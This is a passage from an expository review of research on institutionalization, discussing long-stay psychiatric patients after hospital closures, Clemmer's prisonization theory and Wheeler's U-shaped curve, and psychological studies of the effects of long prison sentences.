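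Selection probably didn't hide a large benefit of leaving hospital. The comparison group included only people who had stayed in hospital throughout, so patients who improved a great deal might have been discharged and excluded from it. That should have made leaving look better than it was. But with groups of this size, the researchers had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

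A more important limitation is that patients' daily lives changed less than where they lived. Only one patient moved to independent accommodation. The rest went to staffed homes, nursing homes or board-and-care homes. Rooms and services became much less restrictive, but scores for patients' activities and personal possessions, two of the things that Barton, and Wing and Brown, thought mattered most, did not change significantly. An empty life outside the hospital could explain the patients' continued withdrawal, as it could for the discharged patients whom Johnstone and colleagues traced.

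Before the move, only a third of the Cane Hill group wished to stay in hospital, even though they had been inpatients for three decades. By contrast, hardly any of the longest-staying women in Wing and Brown's 1960 survey had wanted to leave, though the two groups were asked different questions. By the 1990s, leaving meant moving to a staffed house that was already arranged, which probably made it more appealing. This fits Abrahamson's argument that much of the earlier reluctance came from having nowhere to go.

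After decades in hospital, most of the discharged patients could still compare two places and prefer one. A year after the move, at least 85% said they preferred their new home to the hospital. Submissive people may tell an interviewer what they think he wants to hear, but these patients also gave specific answers about themselves. Forty per cent had noticed changes for the better since leaving, and 4% had noticed changes for the worse.

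In Berlin, the psychiatrist Stefan Priebe and his colleagues found that long-stay patients who left hospital rated their quality of life more highly than before, though their symptoms showed no clear improvement. The patients were not randomly assigned to leave.

Preparing patients before the move may help. Mastroeni, Bellotti and colleagues (2005), in *Clinical and Social Outcomes five years after closing a mental hospital*, followed all 149 psychiatric residents of a hospital in Como, Italy. Some received six months of intensive, goal-based rehabilitation before they left, and the others received routine care. Assessors who did not know which treatment each patient had received rated the rehabilitation group as significantly less impaired and disabled over the next five years. Both groups left the hospital, so the move cannot explain the difference. If the groups were similar at the start,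 rehabilitation improved patients' abilities more than the move alone did.

### Before and after the Swedish reform

The closure studies followed people who had already spent decades in hospital, so any early damage would have happened long before the studies began. *Aging of severely mentally ill patients* (Bülow, Finkel and colleagues, 2022) compared people who entered psychiatric care under different systems. In the Swedish municipality of Jönköping, outpatient care largely replaced long hospital stays in the early 1980s. The study covered 451 people first admitted before 1985 and 198 first admitted later. The average birth year in both groups was 1937. The earlier group had spent a total of 4.3 years in hospital, and the later group about six months.

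People who had entered hospital before the reform functioned worse in the 2001 and 2006 surveys than those who entered after it. Longer time in hospital predicted poorer functioning, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex and whether a person had a psychosis. On a 100-point scale, each extra year in hospital went with a score 0.36 points lower in 1996 and 1.63 points lower in 2011. Ten years in hospital would therefore mean a gap of about 4 points in 1996 and 16 in 2011, although the 2011 estimate used only about 80 people. After the researchers accounted for years in hospital, entering before or after the reform made no difference.

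Bülow and colleagues suggest that institutionalization partly explains the result, but they had no measure of how severe each person's illness was, so the sicker patients may have stayed longer. The groups also differed in ways that are hard to adjust for. The earlier patients first entered hospital at 38 on average and the later ones at 54. By that age, more of the later patients had married and built an ordinary life.

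It is also puzzling that the two groups functioned about equally well in 1996, more than ten years after the reform, and diverged only later. Harm from hospital might emerge as people age and need to adapt. But some people in the later group were first admitted after 1996, so only the later surveys could include them. The gap may have opened partly because they were healthier.

An earlier Swedish experiment avoided some of these problems. In 1983 Lindholm compared former mental hospital patients under the new, locally based form of care with a control group under the traditional one. According to Bülow and colleagues, the groups did not differ in social functioning, satisfaction or the burden on relatives. These patients had already been through the old hospitals, so the result fits the London finding that better care later does not undo the disability, whatever caused it. The experiment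 did not test whether the new system would have prevented disability in people who had never been long-stay patients.

A 1978 law stopped admissions to Italy's mental hospitals, so the country has had more time to build up a population of patients who were never confined for long. *Schizophrenia in real life*, a study of Italian patients treated mainly outside hospital, found that clinical improvement was achievable but functioning remained the main problem. Long confinement cannot explain poor functioning in patients who never experienced it.

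Even with modern rehabilitation, few of the most disabled patients come to live independently. In *A 10-year follow-up service evaluation of the treatment pathway outcomes for patients*, Edwards, Meaden and Commander (2023) traced 85 people who had been on nine English rehabilitation wards ten years earlier. Fifty-nine had left hospital at some point, but 29 of them had been readmitted, and 19 people had never left. Only nine were living independently at the end of the ten years or when they died. Rehabilitation wards take the patients whom other services have found hardest to discharge, so these figures would look bleak even if the wards worked well.

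## Prisonization: how prisoners take on the inmate culture

While hospital researchers mostly worried about what patients had stopped doing, prison sociologists have been more interested in what prisoners learn from one another. Donald Clemmer, a sociologist for the Illinois prison system in the 1930s, studied this at Menard, a state prison in southern Illinois, and described it in *The Prison Community* (1940). He called the process of taking on the prison's culture "prisonization" and compared it to the way an immigrant to the United States becomes American.

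Clemmer (1950), in *Observations on Imprisonment as a Source of Criminality*, conceded that the comparison between new prisoners and immigrants was loose, because most new prisoners already resemble the men inside. They have less to learn than an immigrant does, mainly particular customs and ways of behaving in a group. Sobecki (2020), in *Donald Clemmer's Concept of Prisonisation*, explains that Clemmer used "culture" broadly, to cover the official regulations and the daily routine as well as prisoners' opinions about judges, relatives, sex and work. A man can therefore learn a lot of prison culture without coming to approve of crime.

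### What every prisoner learns

Some parts of prisonization affect every prisoner. In Clemmer's account, a new prisoner first becomes an anonymous member of a subordinate group. A number replaces his name, he dresses like everyone else, and he soon learns that the warden is all-powerful. Within a few months, even a prisoner who keeps to himself calls the officers "screws" and the doctor the "croaker". He wears his cap the way the others do, eats in a hurry and copies their tricks for getting food.

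The prisoner's attitude to being looked after changes more slowly. At first he accepts food, shelter, clothing and work without thinking about it. After some weeks or months of talking to other prisoners, he decides that the prison ought to provide for him and that he owes nothing in return. Sobecki reports this as a recognition that prisoners "are not owed anything", which reverses Clemmer's meaning. Later the prisoner wants a good job, usually a comfortable and fairly isolated one where he can serve his time without conflict.

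Clemmer called these influences the universal factors of prisonization. He believed that many years of them could make a happy life in any community almost impossible, even for a man who took on nothing else from the other prisoners. People who served only a year or so usually adapted to life outside without much difficulty. This part of his theory is closest to the institutionalization syndrome, since a man who expects others to supply his needs may stop trying to supply them himself. But Clemmer gave no figures for it, and some of these changes, such as answering to a number, reveal little about a prisoner's character because he has no choice about them.

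### What makes some prisoners go further

Clemmer was more concerned about the prisoners who came to share the criminal outlook of the men around them. He listed seven conditions for the least and the greatest degree of prisonization:

| Condition | Least prisonized | Most prisonized |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Short | Many years |
| Earlier relationships | Adequate, leaving a fairly stable personality | Inadequate, but with a capacity for strong convictions and loyalty |
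| Ties outside | Continue | Few good ones |
| Close groups of prisoners | Stays out, but gets on with others | Ready to join |
| Prisoners' code | Does not accept it blindly, and sometimes helps staff | Accepts it almost blindly |
| Cellmates and workmates | By chance, neither leaders nor fully part of the culture | By chance, men with a similar outlook |
| Activities | Serious work and recreation | Gambling and what Clemmer called "abnormal" sex |

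The list mixes causes with results. A man who accepts the code blindly is already prisonized, so his acceptance cannot explain how he became prisonized. Sentence length, earlier relationships and the choice of cellmate are closer to causes, because a researcher can record them before the man has changed. Cellmates would provide the best test. If staff really assign cells by chance, men who share with committed members of the inmate culture should start out much like other prisoners, and any later difference would probably come from the cellmate.

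Clemmer thought the most important influence was membership of a small, close group, which he called a primary group. But *Prisonisering*, a critical review by the Norwegian criminologist Olaussen, reports that only about 18% of Clemmer's prisoners were close to a handful of others. Another 42% had only superficial contact with groups, and 40% were in no real group at all. The men in close groups were younger, somewhat more intelligent and more criminal than the rest. They may have joined because they already had the outlook that the group seemed to give them.

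Clemmer also thought that prisonization could reverse. A man might take on the culture almost completely, then drop out of his group and spend months or years as a loner before joining in again. For this reason Clemmer wanted researchers to study each case individually, and he ruled out quantitative methods. Those who later tested his theory sensibly ignored this, since case studies alone could not show how common any pattern was. Clemmer admitted in 1950 that there was no scientific evidence of how far prison culture shaped anyone, only observations and "rather crude deductions".

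### The inmate code

The code is the part of prison culture that prisoners enforce on one another. Sobecki distinguishes customs, which people simply follow, from mores, which carry a penalty when broken. How a man wears his cap is a custom, so nobody punishes him for wearing it oddly. Informing on another prisoner breaks the mores, and other prisoners may beat the informer or refuse to live on the same wing as him.

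Clemmer found some agreement among prisoners on five values, which Olaussen lists. Almost all wanted to be free, and nearly as many held that a prisoner should not help the staff. Fewer agreed that prisoners should be loyal to one another, though many thought the sick should receive care, and prisoners often talked about loyalty to their own families. None of these values is directly about committing crimes. In 1960 the American sociologists Gresham Sykes and Sheldon Messinger set out a fuller version of the code. Under this version, prisoners should never inform, get into quarrels, steal from or cheat one another, show weakness, or trust the guards.

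Clemmer saw mostly individualism and conflict among the prisoners, and thought that earlier writers had exaggerated their solidarity. On three occasions, the prison executed a man in the electric chair, and the other prisoners did not even boo together.

Prisoners may also misjudge what other prisoners believe. The Danish criminologist Flemming Balvig analysed 1960s surveys of Danish prisoners and found that they did things they privately thought wrong because they mistakenly thought most other prisoners approved. Something similar may still happen. In a survey of Danish prisons between 2007 and 2009, 53% of prisoners said they had a conversation of more than ten minutes with an officer at most once a month, but 39% wanted more contact with officers.

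This makes prisonization hard to measure. A man who avoids officers because he fears what other prisoners will think obeys the code without believing in it. An observer on the wing would call him prisonized, but a confidential questionnaire might show that he agrees with the staff.

### Wheeler's test

The American sociologist Stanton Wheeler published the best-known test of the theory in 1961. He gave a questionnaire to prisoners at a reformatory in a western state, which held about 750 men aged 16 to 30. He drew a random sample of 295, of whom 237 took part. They read five short stories about conflicts in prison and said whether they agreed with what a character did. For example, an officer might report a man for a minor offence, and another prisoner might defend the officer.

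Officers answered the same questions as the prisoners. Leger (1978), in *Socialization Patterns and Social Roles*, explains that Wheeler kept only stories on which the staff strongly agreed. He could then score each prisoner by how closely the prisoner's answers matched those of the staff, and he treated low agreement as a sign of prisonization. The method measures opinions about staff rules but does not cover slang, gambling, friendships or prisoners' expectation that the prison will provide for them, all of which Clemmer had included.

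When Wheeler grouped the men by time served, fewer of those who had been inside longer agreed strongly with the staff, as Clemmer would have expected. He then divided them by the phase of their sentence. The early group had served less than six months, the late group had less than six months left, and everyone else was in the middle. Olaussen reproduces the results:

| Phase | Men | High agreement with staff | Medium | Low |
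|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 77 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| Middle | 94 | 21% | 65% | 14% |
| Late | 40 | 43% | 33% | 25% |

High agreement fell by more than half and then almost returned to its starting point. These three figures form the U-shaped curve for which the study is famous.

Grouping prisoners by time served can show a different pattern from grouping them by phase of sentence. Suppose two men have each served two years, but one has eight years left and the other goes home next month. If the second man has begun to think like someone outside, an average for everyone who has served two years will hide the change. Grouping by phase avoids this because it puts the two men in different groups.

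Wheeler's explanation was that prisoners look ahead. A man in the middle of his sentence is furthest from life outside, so the opinions of other prisoners matter most to him. As his release approaches, he starts to care more about the people he will live among outside, and adopts their standards before he rejoins them. Sociologists call this anticipatory socialization. Troyer and Frease (1973) took the pattern as a sign that the process was more complicated than Clemmer's theory suggested, but Clemmer had already described men who left the inmate culture and came back to it.

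The rise in low agreement, shown in the last column of the table, gets less attention than the curve. It went from 9% in the early group to 14% in the middle group and 25% in the late group. About the same share of the late group as of the early group strongly supported staff rules, but a far larger share opposed them, so the late group was the most divided of the three. Even if Wheeler was right about anticipation, it cannot have affected everybody. The late figures come from only 40 men, about 17 of them with high agreement and 10 with low.

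### How a curve can appear when nobody changes

Each prisoner answered Wheeler's questions only once, so the curve compares men early in their sentences with different men later in theirs. It describes how one person changes over a sentence only if the groups were alike to begin with. They may well have differed, because men with short sentences spend little or no time in the middle phase.

Suppose a prison admits 100 men with one-year sentences and 100 with five-year sentences every year. Strong agreement with the staff is common among the one-year men, at 70%, and rare among the five-year men, at 20%. Nobody ever changes his mind. On any given day, the prison contains these men:

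| Phase | One-year men | Five-year men | High agreement with staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six months | 50 | 50 | 45% |
| Middle | 0 | 400 | 20% |
| Last six months | 50 | 50 | 45% |

 The real mixture at Wheeler's reformatory would have been less extreme, but a weaker version of the same effect could have deepened his curve.

It could not have produced all of Wheeler's results. In the example, the first and last six months contain the same mixture of men, so both groups should have the same share of opponents, but Wheeler found 9% in the early group and 25% in the late group. Some men may really have turned against the staff. Parole boards may also have already released the more cooperative prisoners, leaving the others to serve until the end.

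The small size of the late group raises a similar doubt. If a prison's population is steady, about as many men leave in six months as arrive, yet Wheeler had 77 men in the early group and only 40 in the late one. Some prisoners may not have known they were about to get parole and so were counted in the middle group. The late group would then include only men who were sure of their release date, and they may have differed from the rest.

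To settle the matter, researchers would have to question the same men soon after arrival, midway through their sentences and shortly before release. Wheeler acknowledged that his question required such data. According to Olaussen, no Norwegian account of the study mentioned this warning, and he knew of no study that had measured prisoners at all three points.

In 1970, the Swedish sociologist Ulla Bondeson surveyed 965 people in 13 prisons and youth institutions, questioning them twice. Among the adult prisoners, neither solidarity with other inmates nor her measure of criminal attitudes changed significantly. But because Swedish sentences were short, she could leave only two months between the surveys. Clemmer expected the deeper kind of prisonization mainly in men who served more than a year, and Bondeson's results provide little evidence about them.

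### Attempts to find the curve again

Peter Garabedian reported a U-shaped curve in 1963, also from a single round of questions, but he added that the pattern varied by social type. "Square Johns", who held conventional values, and "Right Guys", who were loyal to other prisoners, both showed the curve. "Outlaws" moved steadily away from staff norms, while "Politicians", who manipulated both staff and prisoners, hardly changed. If he was right, an average for the whole prison would hide these differences.

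Garabedian had assigned men to each type by their answers to three attitude questions. Leger tested this method in a medium-security prison in the Midwest, where 364 of the 410 prisoners completed his questionnaire. He also asked officers which prisoners were Outlaws and Right Guys, and checked their answers with two prisoners. The attitude questions identified only five of the 19 Outlaws who had taken part and none of the four Right Guys. Garabedian's paths may therefore describe men who gave certain answers rather than men who played those roles in the prison.

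Leger's results offer weak or no support for Wheeler's U-shaped curve, although he called the support strong. The share of prisoners showing high agreement with staff norms was 33% in the early phase, 25% in the middle and 35% in the late phase. These figures form a shallow U, but differences at least as large would occur about 32% of the time if phase made no difference. None of his other four measures varied significantly with phase. The late group had only 29 men, so he could easily have missed a real recovery before release. The early and middle groups were much larger, and a fall as steep as Wheeler's would almost certainly have shown up.

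In 1968, Robert Atchley and Patrick McCabe published the most direct attempt to repeat Wheeler's study. They copied his analysis in a prison of 856 men aged 16 to 33 and collected data from 426 of them, far more than Wheeler had. The overall division into high, medium and low agreement with staff was very similar to his. But agreement was unrelated to the phase of a man's sentence, and low agreement did not rise steadily with time served. They found it inconceivable that none of their results matched Wheeler's, and concluded that prisonization existed but the old explanations of it were weak, or at least not universal.

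The sample was large enough that chance is an unlikely reason for the failure. The prisoners were mostly serving fairly short sentences for less serious crimes, which suggests two other explanations. Perhaps nobody in that prison was ever far enough from release to forget about the outside. Or perhaps the sentences were so alike that each phase contained the same sort of men, which would have removed the sorting effect and the curve it produced. The published result fits both explanations, but only the second undermines Wheeler's theory.

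Scandinavian studies also give the curve little support. Balvig found it in only one of the Danish institutions he examined. In the 2007–2009 survey, Danish prisoners who had served more than six months were more opposed to staff than newer arrivals, and those about to leave were no less opposed than those in the middle of their sentences. This pattern is closer to Clemmer's steady process than to Wheeler's curve, though the survey again compared different people at each stage.

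### Deprivation and importation

*The Society of Captives* (Sykes, 1958), a study of a maximum-security prison in New Jersey, offers one explanation of where the inmate culture comes from. The prison could not control every part of life and had to accommodate its prisoners to some extent. Sykes listed five deprivations, or "pains of imprisonment": the loss of liberty, of goods and services, of heterosexual relationships, of autonomy and of safety. Prisoners can respond by turning on one another or by standing together. The inmate code makes the pains easier to bear, because a man surrounded by loyal companions is safer and can keep some self-respect when the staff treat him as worthless.

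John Irwin and Donald Cressey objected in 1962 that this overlooked what prisoners bring with them. They described three groups. Professional thieves had learned a rule against informing outside prison. "Convicts" had often been in institutions since childhood and sought status and privileges inside. The third group had conventional values and mostly kept away from the other two. On this importation account, a thief who refuses to talk to officers is treating them as he used to treat the police, not following a rule he learned in prison.

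The accounts lead to different expectations:

| Comparison | Deprivation | Importation |
|---|---|---|
| Strict and relaxed prisons with similar prisoners | More opposition to staff in the strict ones | Little difference |
| Experienced criminals and first offenders in one prison | Attitudes become more alike with time | The experienced criminals are more opposed from the start |
| Similar prisons in different countries | Similar inmate cultures | Cultures vary with the crime and customs outside |

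Hugh Cline compared 15 prisons in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, using data Wheeler collected in the early 1960s. He scored each prison on six restrictions on social contact. Deprivation theory implies that prisoners should be more hostile to staff where restrictions are greater, but the correlation was negative (−0.36). It became −0.76 when he left out an unusual Finnish institution. A result that depends so heavily on one prison is not very secure, but neither figure supports the theory. However, Cline measured only one kind of deprivation, and prisoners might care more about safety or autonomy.

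He suggested that a fairly open prison constantly reminds prisoners of ordinary life, which makes the remaining restrictions seem worse by comparison. This would still be a form of deprivation, judged by a standard that prisoners bring from outside.

Cline's data also seemed to support importation, because hostile attitudes were more common among people who had been in prison before, had lived in a child welfare institution, or had been very young at their first arrest. But the first two factors both involve earlier time in an institution. A man on his fourth sentence may arrive with hostility he acquired during the first three, so his record could support either account. Age at first arrest is a better measure because a first arrest usually comes before any long confinement.

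Wheeler's comparison with Norway is stronger evidence for importation. He thought Botsfengslet, a prison in Oslo, was very like the one Sykes had studied, with the usual deprivations, yet he found almost no inmate culture there. Prisoners had little slang of their own, rarely fought, and did not always punish informers severely, though they shared the American rule against asking what a man was in for. Wheeler's main explanation was that Norway had no violent criminal subculture for prisoners to bring in.

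Other differences could also explain this. Sentences at Botsfengslet averaged just over a year, compared with two to five years in similar American prisons, and the men spent more time alone in their cells. Of the men, 43% said they had made no friends there, against about 10% in comparable American prisons. Men who seldom meet cannot easily build a culture, whatever traditions they bring with them. The comparison shows that deprivation alone is not enough to produce an inmate culture, but it does not establish that criminal traditions from outside are also needed.

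Ronald Akers and his colleagues studied prisons in five countries and reported in 1977 that people in less restrictive or more treatment-oriented settings were less prisonized. This suggests that conditions inside matter, as deprivation theory predicts, but the difference could also arise because prison systems commonly send cooperative prisoners to easier settings.

### Putting both in one analysis

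Because each account can explain some of the evidence, later researchers usually measured both kinds of influence and compared them statistically. In 2007, Mandeep Dhami, Peter Ayton and George Loewenstein studied how federally sentenced prisoners' time served on their current sentence and quality of life before prison related to their behaviour, social life, thoughts and feelings inside. The effects were small overall, and much of the difference between prisoners remained unexplained.

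This makes the disagreement between the two accounts look less important than textbooks suggest. But time served is only a rough measure of deprivation. Of two people who have each served three years, one may have had a workshop job and weekly visits while the other was locked up for most of the day. With better measures of conditions, researchers might find that the prison itself has a larger effect.

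The Danish survey of 2007–2009 asked 803 prisoners in twelve institutions about their backgrounds and sentences. Prisoners with more than five earlier prison sentences had about three times the odds of a high prisonization score as those serving their first. Those in the middle phase of their sentence had about twice the odds of those in their first six months. Younger prisoners also scored higher than those over 40. Scores did not differ between open and closed prisons, which fits poorly with the deprivation account. Fewer than half of those who received the questionnaire completed it, and the number of earlier sentences could again reflect earlier prisonization.

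Inmate culture may also depend on gender. Rose Giallombardo studied a women's prison and did not find the pattern that sociologists had described among men. She argued in 1966 that male prisoners' toughness and rivalry came from men's roles outside prison, and that women brought different roles in with them. If she was right, some of what Clemmer called prison culture was ordinary male behaviour brought in from outside.

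### Does prisonization lead to more crime?

Much of the interest in prisonization comes from the fear that it makes people more criminal. Clemmer thought it probably did, since a prisoner's existing criminality might grow stronger inside and remain after release. But he did not claim a close connection, and he allowed that a man who never joined the inmate culture could be more criminal than one who fully joined it. His evidence was that between 40% and 80% of American prisoners returned to prison. These rates do not show that prison was the cause, because many of these men might have offended again whatever sentence they received.

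Bondeson later followed the criminal records of 656 people from six of her institutions for about ten years. Those who had expressed more solidarity with other inmates, the measure most like Wheeler's, did not reoffend significantly sooner in any of the six. Lena Roxell, another Swedish researcher, tested the related idea that prisoners find new partners in crime. She followed 3,930 former prisoners for about two and a half years. The police suspected 73% of them of new offences, but only 2% of offending with someone they had served time with, and some of those pairs already knew each other before serving time together. Prisoners could still learn techniques or attitudes from fellow inmates they never see again, and the police do not discover every partnership.

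Olaussen concludes that there is no basis for saying that prisoners become prisonized, and recommends that Norwegian researchers either drop the theory or test it against importation. His conclusion goes rather far, because most of the studies he reviews could not have shown convincingly that prison changes people's attitudes, even if it does. Prisoners clearly learn slang, routines and whom not to talk to. It is doubtful that this learning is deep and lasting, and the psychological tests given to long-term prisoners measure other things.

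Writers still tend to describe Clemmer's theory more confidently than he did. Sobecki, for example, says that prisoners end up internalizing a criminal perspective, whereas Clemmer expected this of only some. A new edition of *The Prison Community* (Clemmer, Wildeman and Wakefield, 2025) makes it easier to compare such descriptions with the 1940 text. It adds an introduction that places the book in a contemporary context and keeps the foreword by Cressey, who had helped to develop the importation account.

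The publisher's description of the new edition connects the book with network science, the study of who is linked to whom. This could help answer the question that Clemmer's primary groups left open. Researchers could ask prisoners about their opinions and friends on arrival and every few months afterwards. If the groups change people, a man's opinions should move towards his friends' after he meets them, but if he chooses friends who already agree with him, their opinions should be similar from the start.

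## Measured change over long prison sentences

Sociologists who studied inmate culture mostly asked prisoners for their opinions. Psychologists instead tested whether long sentences made people ill, miserable or slow-witted, and most found less damage than they had expected. But few measured initiative, so prisoners could have done well on the tests while becoming dependent on the prison.

### What counts as adjustment

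Researchers have used "prison adjustment" to mean several things. Some count misconduct, the rule-breaking that officers record. Others measure distress, such as anxiety and depression, or study coping, how prisoners deal with the problems of prison life. Attitude scales measure prisoners' opinions of themselves, the staff and the law, and cognitive tests measure memory, reasoning and speed.

The same man can do well on one measure and badly on another. *Mature Coping Among Life-Sentenced Inmates*, based on interviews with 15 men, describes one who said he did very well in prison. He said, "I accept that I have no control over anything," and went along with the schedule. He was also chronically unhappy, as were all but one of the others. A man like him would probably have a clean disciplinary record and a poor distress score, and neither would measure whether he could still plan his own week.

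Good conduct in prison may be a bad sign. Heskin (1974), in *Personality and attitude changes associated with long-term imprisonment*, quotes Alexander Maconochie, a reformer who ran the penal settlement on Norfolk Island. Maconochie wrote in 1846 that good prisoners were usually bad men, because a prison that rewards submission prepares people to give in to other pressures later. Heskin thought English prisons still had this fault, since prisoners made only trivial decisions and had to petition the governor for even simple requests. A prisoner who no longer wanted anything would send no petitions and give the staff no trouble, so his conduct would appear good.

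The American criminologist Kevin Wright, in *Improving Correctional Classification Through a Study of the Placement of Inmates*, examined how prisoners' characteristics relate to their adjustment in different settings. His Prison Adjustment Questionnaire covers problems such as trouble sleeping, anger, heated arguments, fights, injuries and fear of attack. According to *Exploring prison adjustment among female inmates*, the first half of the questionnaire compares prisoners' adjustment in prison with their adjustment outside, and the second half is about quality of life. The comparison takes some account of earlier problems, but someone in his fifteenth year has to remember how well he slept before prison, and someone whose life outside was violent may find prison an improvement.

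These problems do not include a lack of initiative. A man who stays in his cell, talks to nobody and sleeps well will have few arguments and no fights, so he will score as better adjusted than a man who starts a chess club and quarrels with an officer about the room. When 777 women in maximum security completed the questionnaire, their answers formed two broad groups, which *Exploring prison adjustment among female inmates* labels distress and conflict. Neither group covers whether a woman makes plans or starts anything on her own.

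*Prisoners and Locus of Control*, published in 1992, introduced a scale that measures how far prisoners believe that their own actions, rather than other people or luck, decide what happens to them. The first tests supported its reliability, though it still needed revision. But prisoners who believe they have control may not use it, and those who say that officers control their day are often describing it accurately.

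### The Durham tests

By the late 1960s, more British prisoners were serving very long sentences, but according to a 1968 official report, there were virtually no hard facts about the effects. A group at Durham University set out to provide some. *The cognitive effects of long term imprisonment* (Banister, 1978) describes tests of intelligence, memory, reaction time and dexterity on 215 men in several English prisons, all serving at least ten years or an indeterminate sentence, such as life.

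Banister compared men of similar age who had spent different amounts of time in prison, then retested 154 of them after an average of 19 months. He could not retest the other 61 because 40 had left prison, 18 refused, two were in hospital and one had died.

He found no general decline in intelligence. At the first testing, the average IQ was between 108 and 110 in all four groups. The table gives results from the second testing, along with those of 30 men who were not prisoners:

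| Group | Men | Average years in prison at first test | IQ | Pegboard assembly score (higher is faster) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 2.5 | 113.7 | 76.8 |
| 2 | 38 | 4.9 | 116.3 | 79.3 |
| 3 | 32 | 6.8 | 112.8 | 71.3 |
| 4 | 14 | 11.6 | 110.8 | 74.0 |
| Not in prison | 30 | none | 114.1 | 74.6 |

Banister concluded that long imprisonment probably slowed complex hand movements, because the third group was significantly slower than the second at assembling parts on a pegboard. This evidence is rather weak, because the fourth group had been inside longest but was faster than the third, and none of the groups differed significantly from the men outside. Between their two tests, the prisoners became faster, gaining 1.6 points on average against 2.5 for the comparison group, a difference that was also not significant.

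He had originally grouped the men by when their current sentence began. When this produced no consistent pattern, he regrouped them by total time in prison, including earlier sentences. The new grouping makes sense, since a man on his fourth sentence may have been inside for many more years than the start date of that sentence suggests. But trying a second grouping, with 37 scores to compare, made a chance difference more likely.

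The intelligence results are more trustworthy because they come from testing the same men twice. Both groups did better on the second IQ test, as people often do when they have seen the questions before. The prisoners' verbal IQ rose by 4.2 points and the comparison group's by 0.8, a significant difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Non-verbal IQ rose by about five points in both groups. The prisoners may have been reading more, though 30 men are a small group for judging what would have happened outside prison.

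Finding a fair comparison group was difficult. Banister began with 50 forestry workers, but they were clumsier than the prisoners on the pegboard, which could have been misread as evidence that prison improved dexterity. Most of the slow men used power saws, and the vibration had probably damaged their fingers. Banister dropped the saw users and recruited army reservists with jobs in towns.

None of these tests measured initiative. The examiner explained each task, put the materials in front of the prisoner and told him when to start. In one test, prisoners traced a path through a spiral maze, and every 15 seconds the examiner sharply urged them to hurry. Like the patients in Wing and Freudenberg's workshop, a prisoner with little initiative could do well because somebody was pushing him.

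Heskin gave personality and attitude tests over the same interval. The personality questionnaires covered traits such as extraversion, anxiety, hostility and self-sufficiency. In the attitude tests, prisoners rated themselves, their work and other concepts on scales between opposite adjectives. The Durham group's comparisons of different men suggested that those who had served longer were more hostile and thought less of themselves. But in 1976 the group reported that hostility had fallen when the same men took the test again. As with Wheeler's curve, differences between men at different stages did not reliably show how individual men changed.

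A self-sufficiency questionnaire measures something closer to initiative than a pegboard test does. But a man can prefer to do things alone and still do very little. Prisoners may also answer as they would have before their arrest, because they have had few chances to test themselves since.

### Sapsford's life-sentence prisoners

The British psychologist Roger Sapsford tested and interviewed 60 men serving life sentences and published the results in 1978. He compared new arrivals, men in their sixth year and men who had served an average of about 14 years. Only three of the 60 seemed to have failed to cope, and those who had served longest were less anxious and depressed than the others.

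They were also more introverted, depended more on staff for direction, and thought less about the future. This is much closer to institutionalization syndrome than anything in the Durham results. It also shows how a prisoner can seem better and worse at once, since he may worry less partly because he has stopped making plans.

But Sapsford saw each man at only one stage. Most life-sentence prisoners in England then left prison after about ten years, so the group that had served 14 years included many whom the authorities had decided to keep. The Parole Board considered a prisoner's plans for release. A man without plans might be kept longer, and his dependence would then be a reason for his long imprisonment rather than a result.

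Banister's figures give some idea of how strongly parole selects for intelligence. He compared 36 men whom the Parole Board had released with 84 similar men it had considered but not released. The released men had an average IQ of 113 and the others 108, though this difference was not significant at the usual level. If the Board selected more strongly for initiative than for intelligence, that selection could explain much of Sapsford's result. To test this, a researcher would have to measure men's dependence on staff soon after sentence and again before the first parole decision.

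### Canadian prisoners over seven years

Following the same people from the start of their sentences largely avoids this problem. For *Coping, Behavior, and Adaptation in Prison Inmates* (1988), Edward Zamble and Frank Porporino interviewed 122 men imprisoned in Ontario soon after arrival, some months later and again after more than a year. Many were severely distressed at first, but most felt better with time. Although some remained disturbed well into their terms, Zamble and Porporino found little sign of general or lasting emotional damage.

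Zamble and Porporino also asked how the men had dealt with problems before prison. Many had coped badly and seldom planned ahead, and they mostly carried on the same way inside. The researchers compared prison to a deep freeze for behaviour. A prisoner has few chances to practise better ways of handling problems, so he may leave with the same habits he brought in.

This supports the explanation based on prior character. Someone who first met these men on the day of their release might blame prison for their poor planning, but they had planned just as poorly before their arrest. Prison can still do harm, because a man of 30 who has learned nothing about running a household since he was 20 has fallen behind others his age even if he has not changed.

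In 1992 Zamble reported on 25 long-term prisoners he had followed for more than seven years. He again found no general deterioration. Work took up more of their day than any other activity, and the time they spent on it had grown. They spent less time socializing with other prisoners, but their contact with people outside did not show the steady fall one would expect if they were gradually losing interest in life outside.

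A record of how people spend their time could measure initiative if it separated what they chose from what staff assigned. More hours at work may mean that a prisoner looked for a better job, or that officers who had come to trust him gave him one. Because the study included only 25 people, it also had a good chance of detecting a change only if the change was about 0.6 standard deviations or larger. The results make a widespread collapse unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of initiative.

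### The dispute over harm

In 1990, the Canadian psychologists James Bonta and Paul Gendreau reviewed research on long prison sentences, crowding, solitary confinement, death row and the health effects of prison. They concluded that the evidence did not show prison to be inevitably harmful, and that people differed greatly in how they adapted. The Durham, Sapsford and Zamble results all support this conclusion, but not the stronger claim that long sentences do no harm, which Bonta and Gendreau did not make.

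Critics replied that researchers had failed to find some harms because they had not looked for them. In 2005 Alison Liebling and Shadd Maruna argued that research on psychological deterioration had missed much of what made prison painful, including fear, powerlessness and uncertainty. The objection is especially strong for dependence, as the measures used in the older studies show:

| Study | People | Follow-up | Closest measure to initiative |
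|---|---|---|---|
| Durham group | 215, of whom 154 took the tests twice | 19 months | Questions about personality, including self-sufficiency |
| Sapsford | 60 | None | Dependence on staff for direction |
| Zamble and Porporino | 122 | More than a year | Planning when dealing with problems |
| Zamble | 25 | More than 7 years | Use of time |

Only Sapsford measured dependence on staff directly, and he found more of it among men who had served longer. The other studies therefore do not contradict him, but a single study without a follow-up is weak evidence that long imprisonment makes men more dependent.

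Prisoners' own reports do not settle the question. When Barry Richards in England and Timothy Flanagan in the United States asked long-term prisoners about their problems, the prisoners did not rank becoming institutionalized among the worst. Flanagan wondered whether the men had been afraid of looking weak. Banister noticed that prisoners often talked about deterioration, but nearly always in somebody else. Those he asked usually said they had escaped it because they knew the danger and kept busy. Many may have been right, but someone who gradually stops making decisions may not notice the change.

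Another objection is that the people who drop out of studies would have changed the results. In the Durham research, refusals probably didn't seriously affect the finding on intelligence. If all 18 men who refused the second test had lost 15 points of verbal IQ, a very large fall, including them with the 154 who took it would reduce the average gain from 4.2 points to about 2.2, still more than the comparison group gained.

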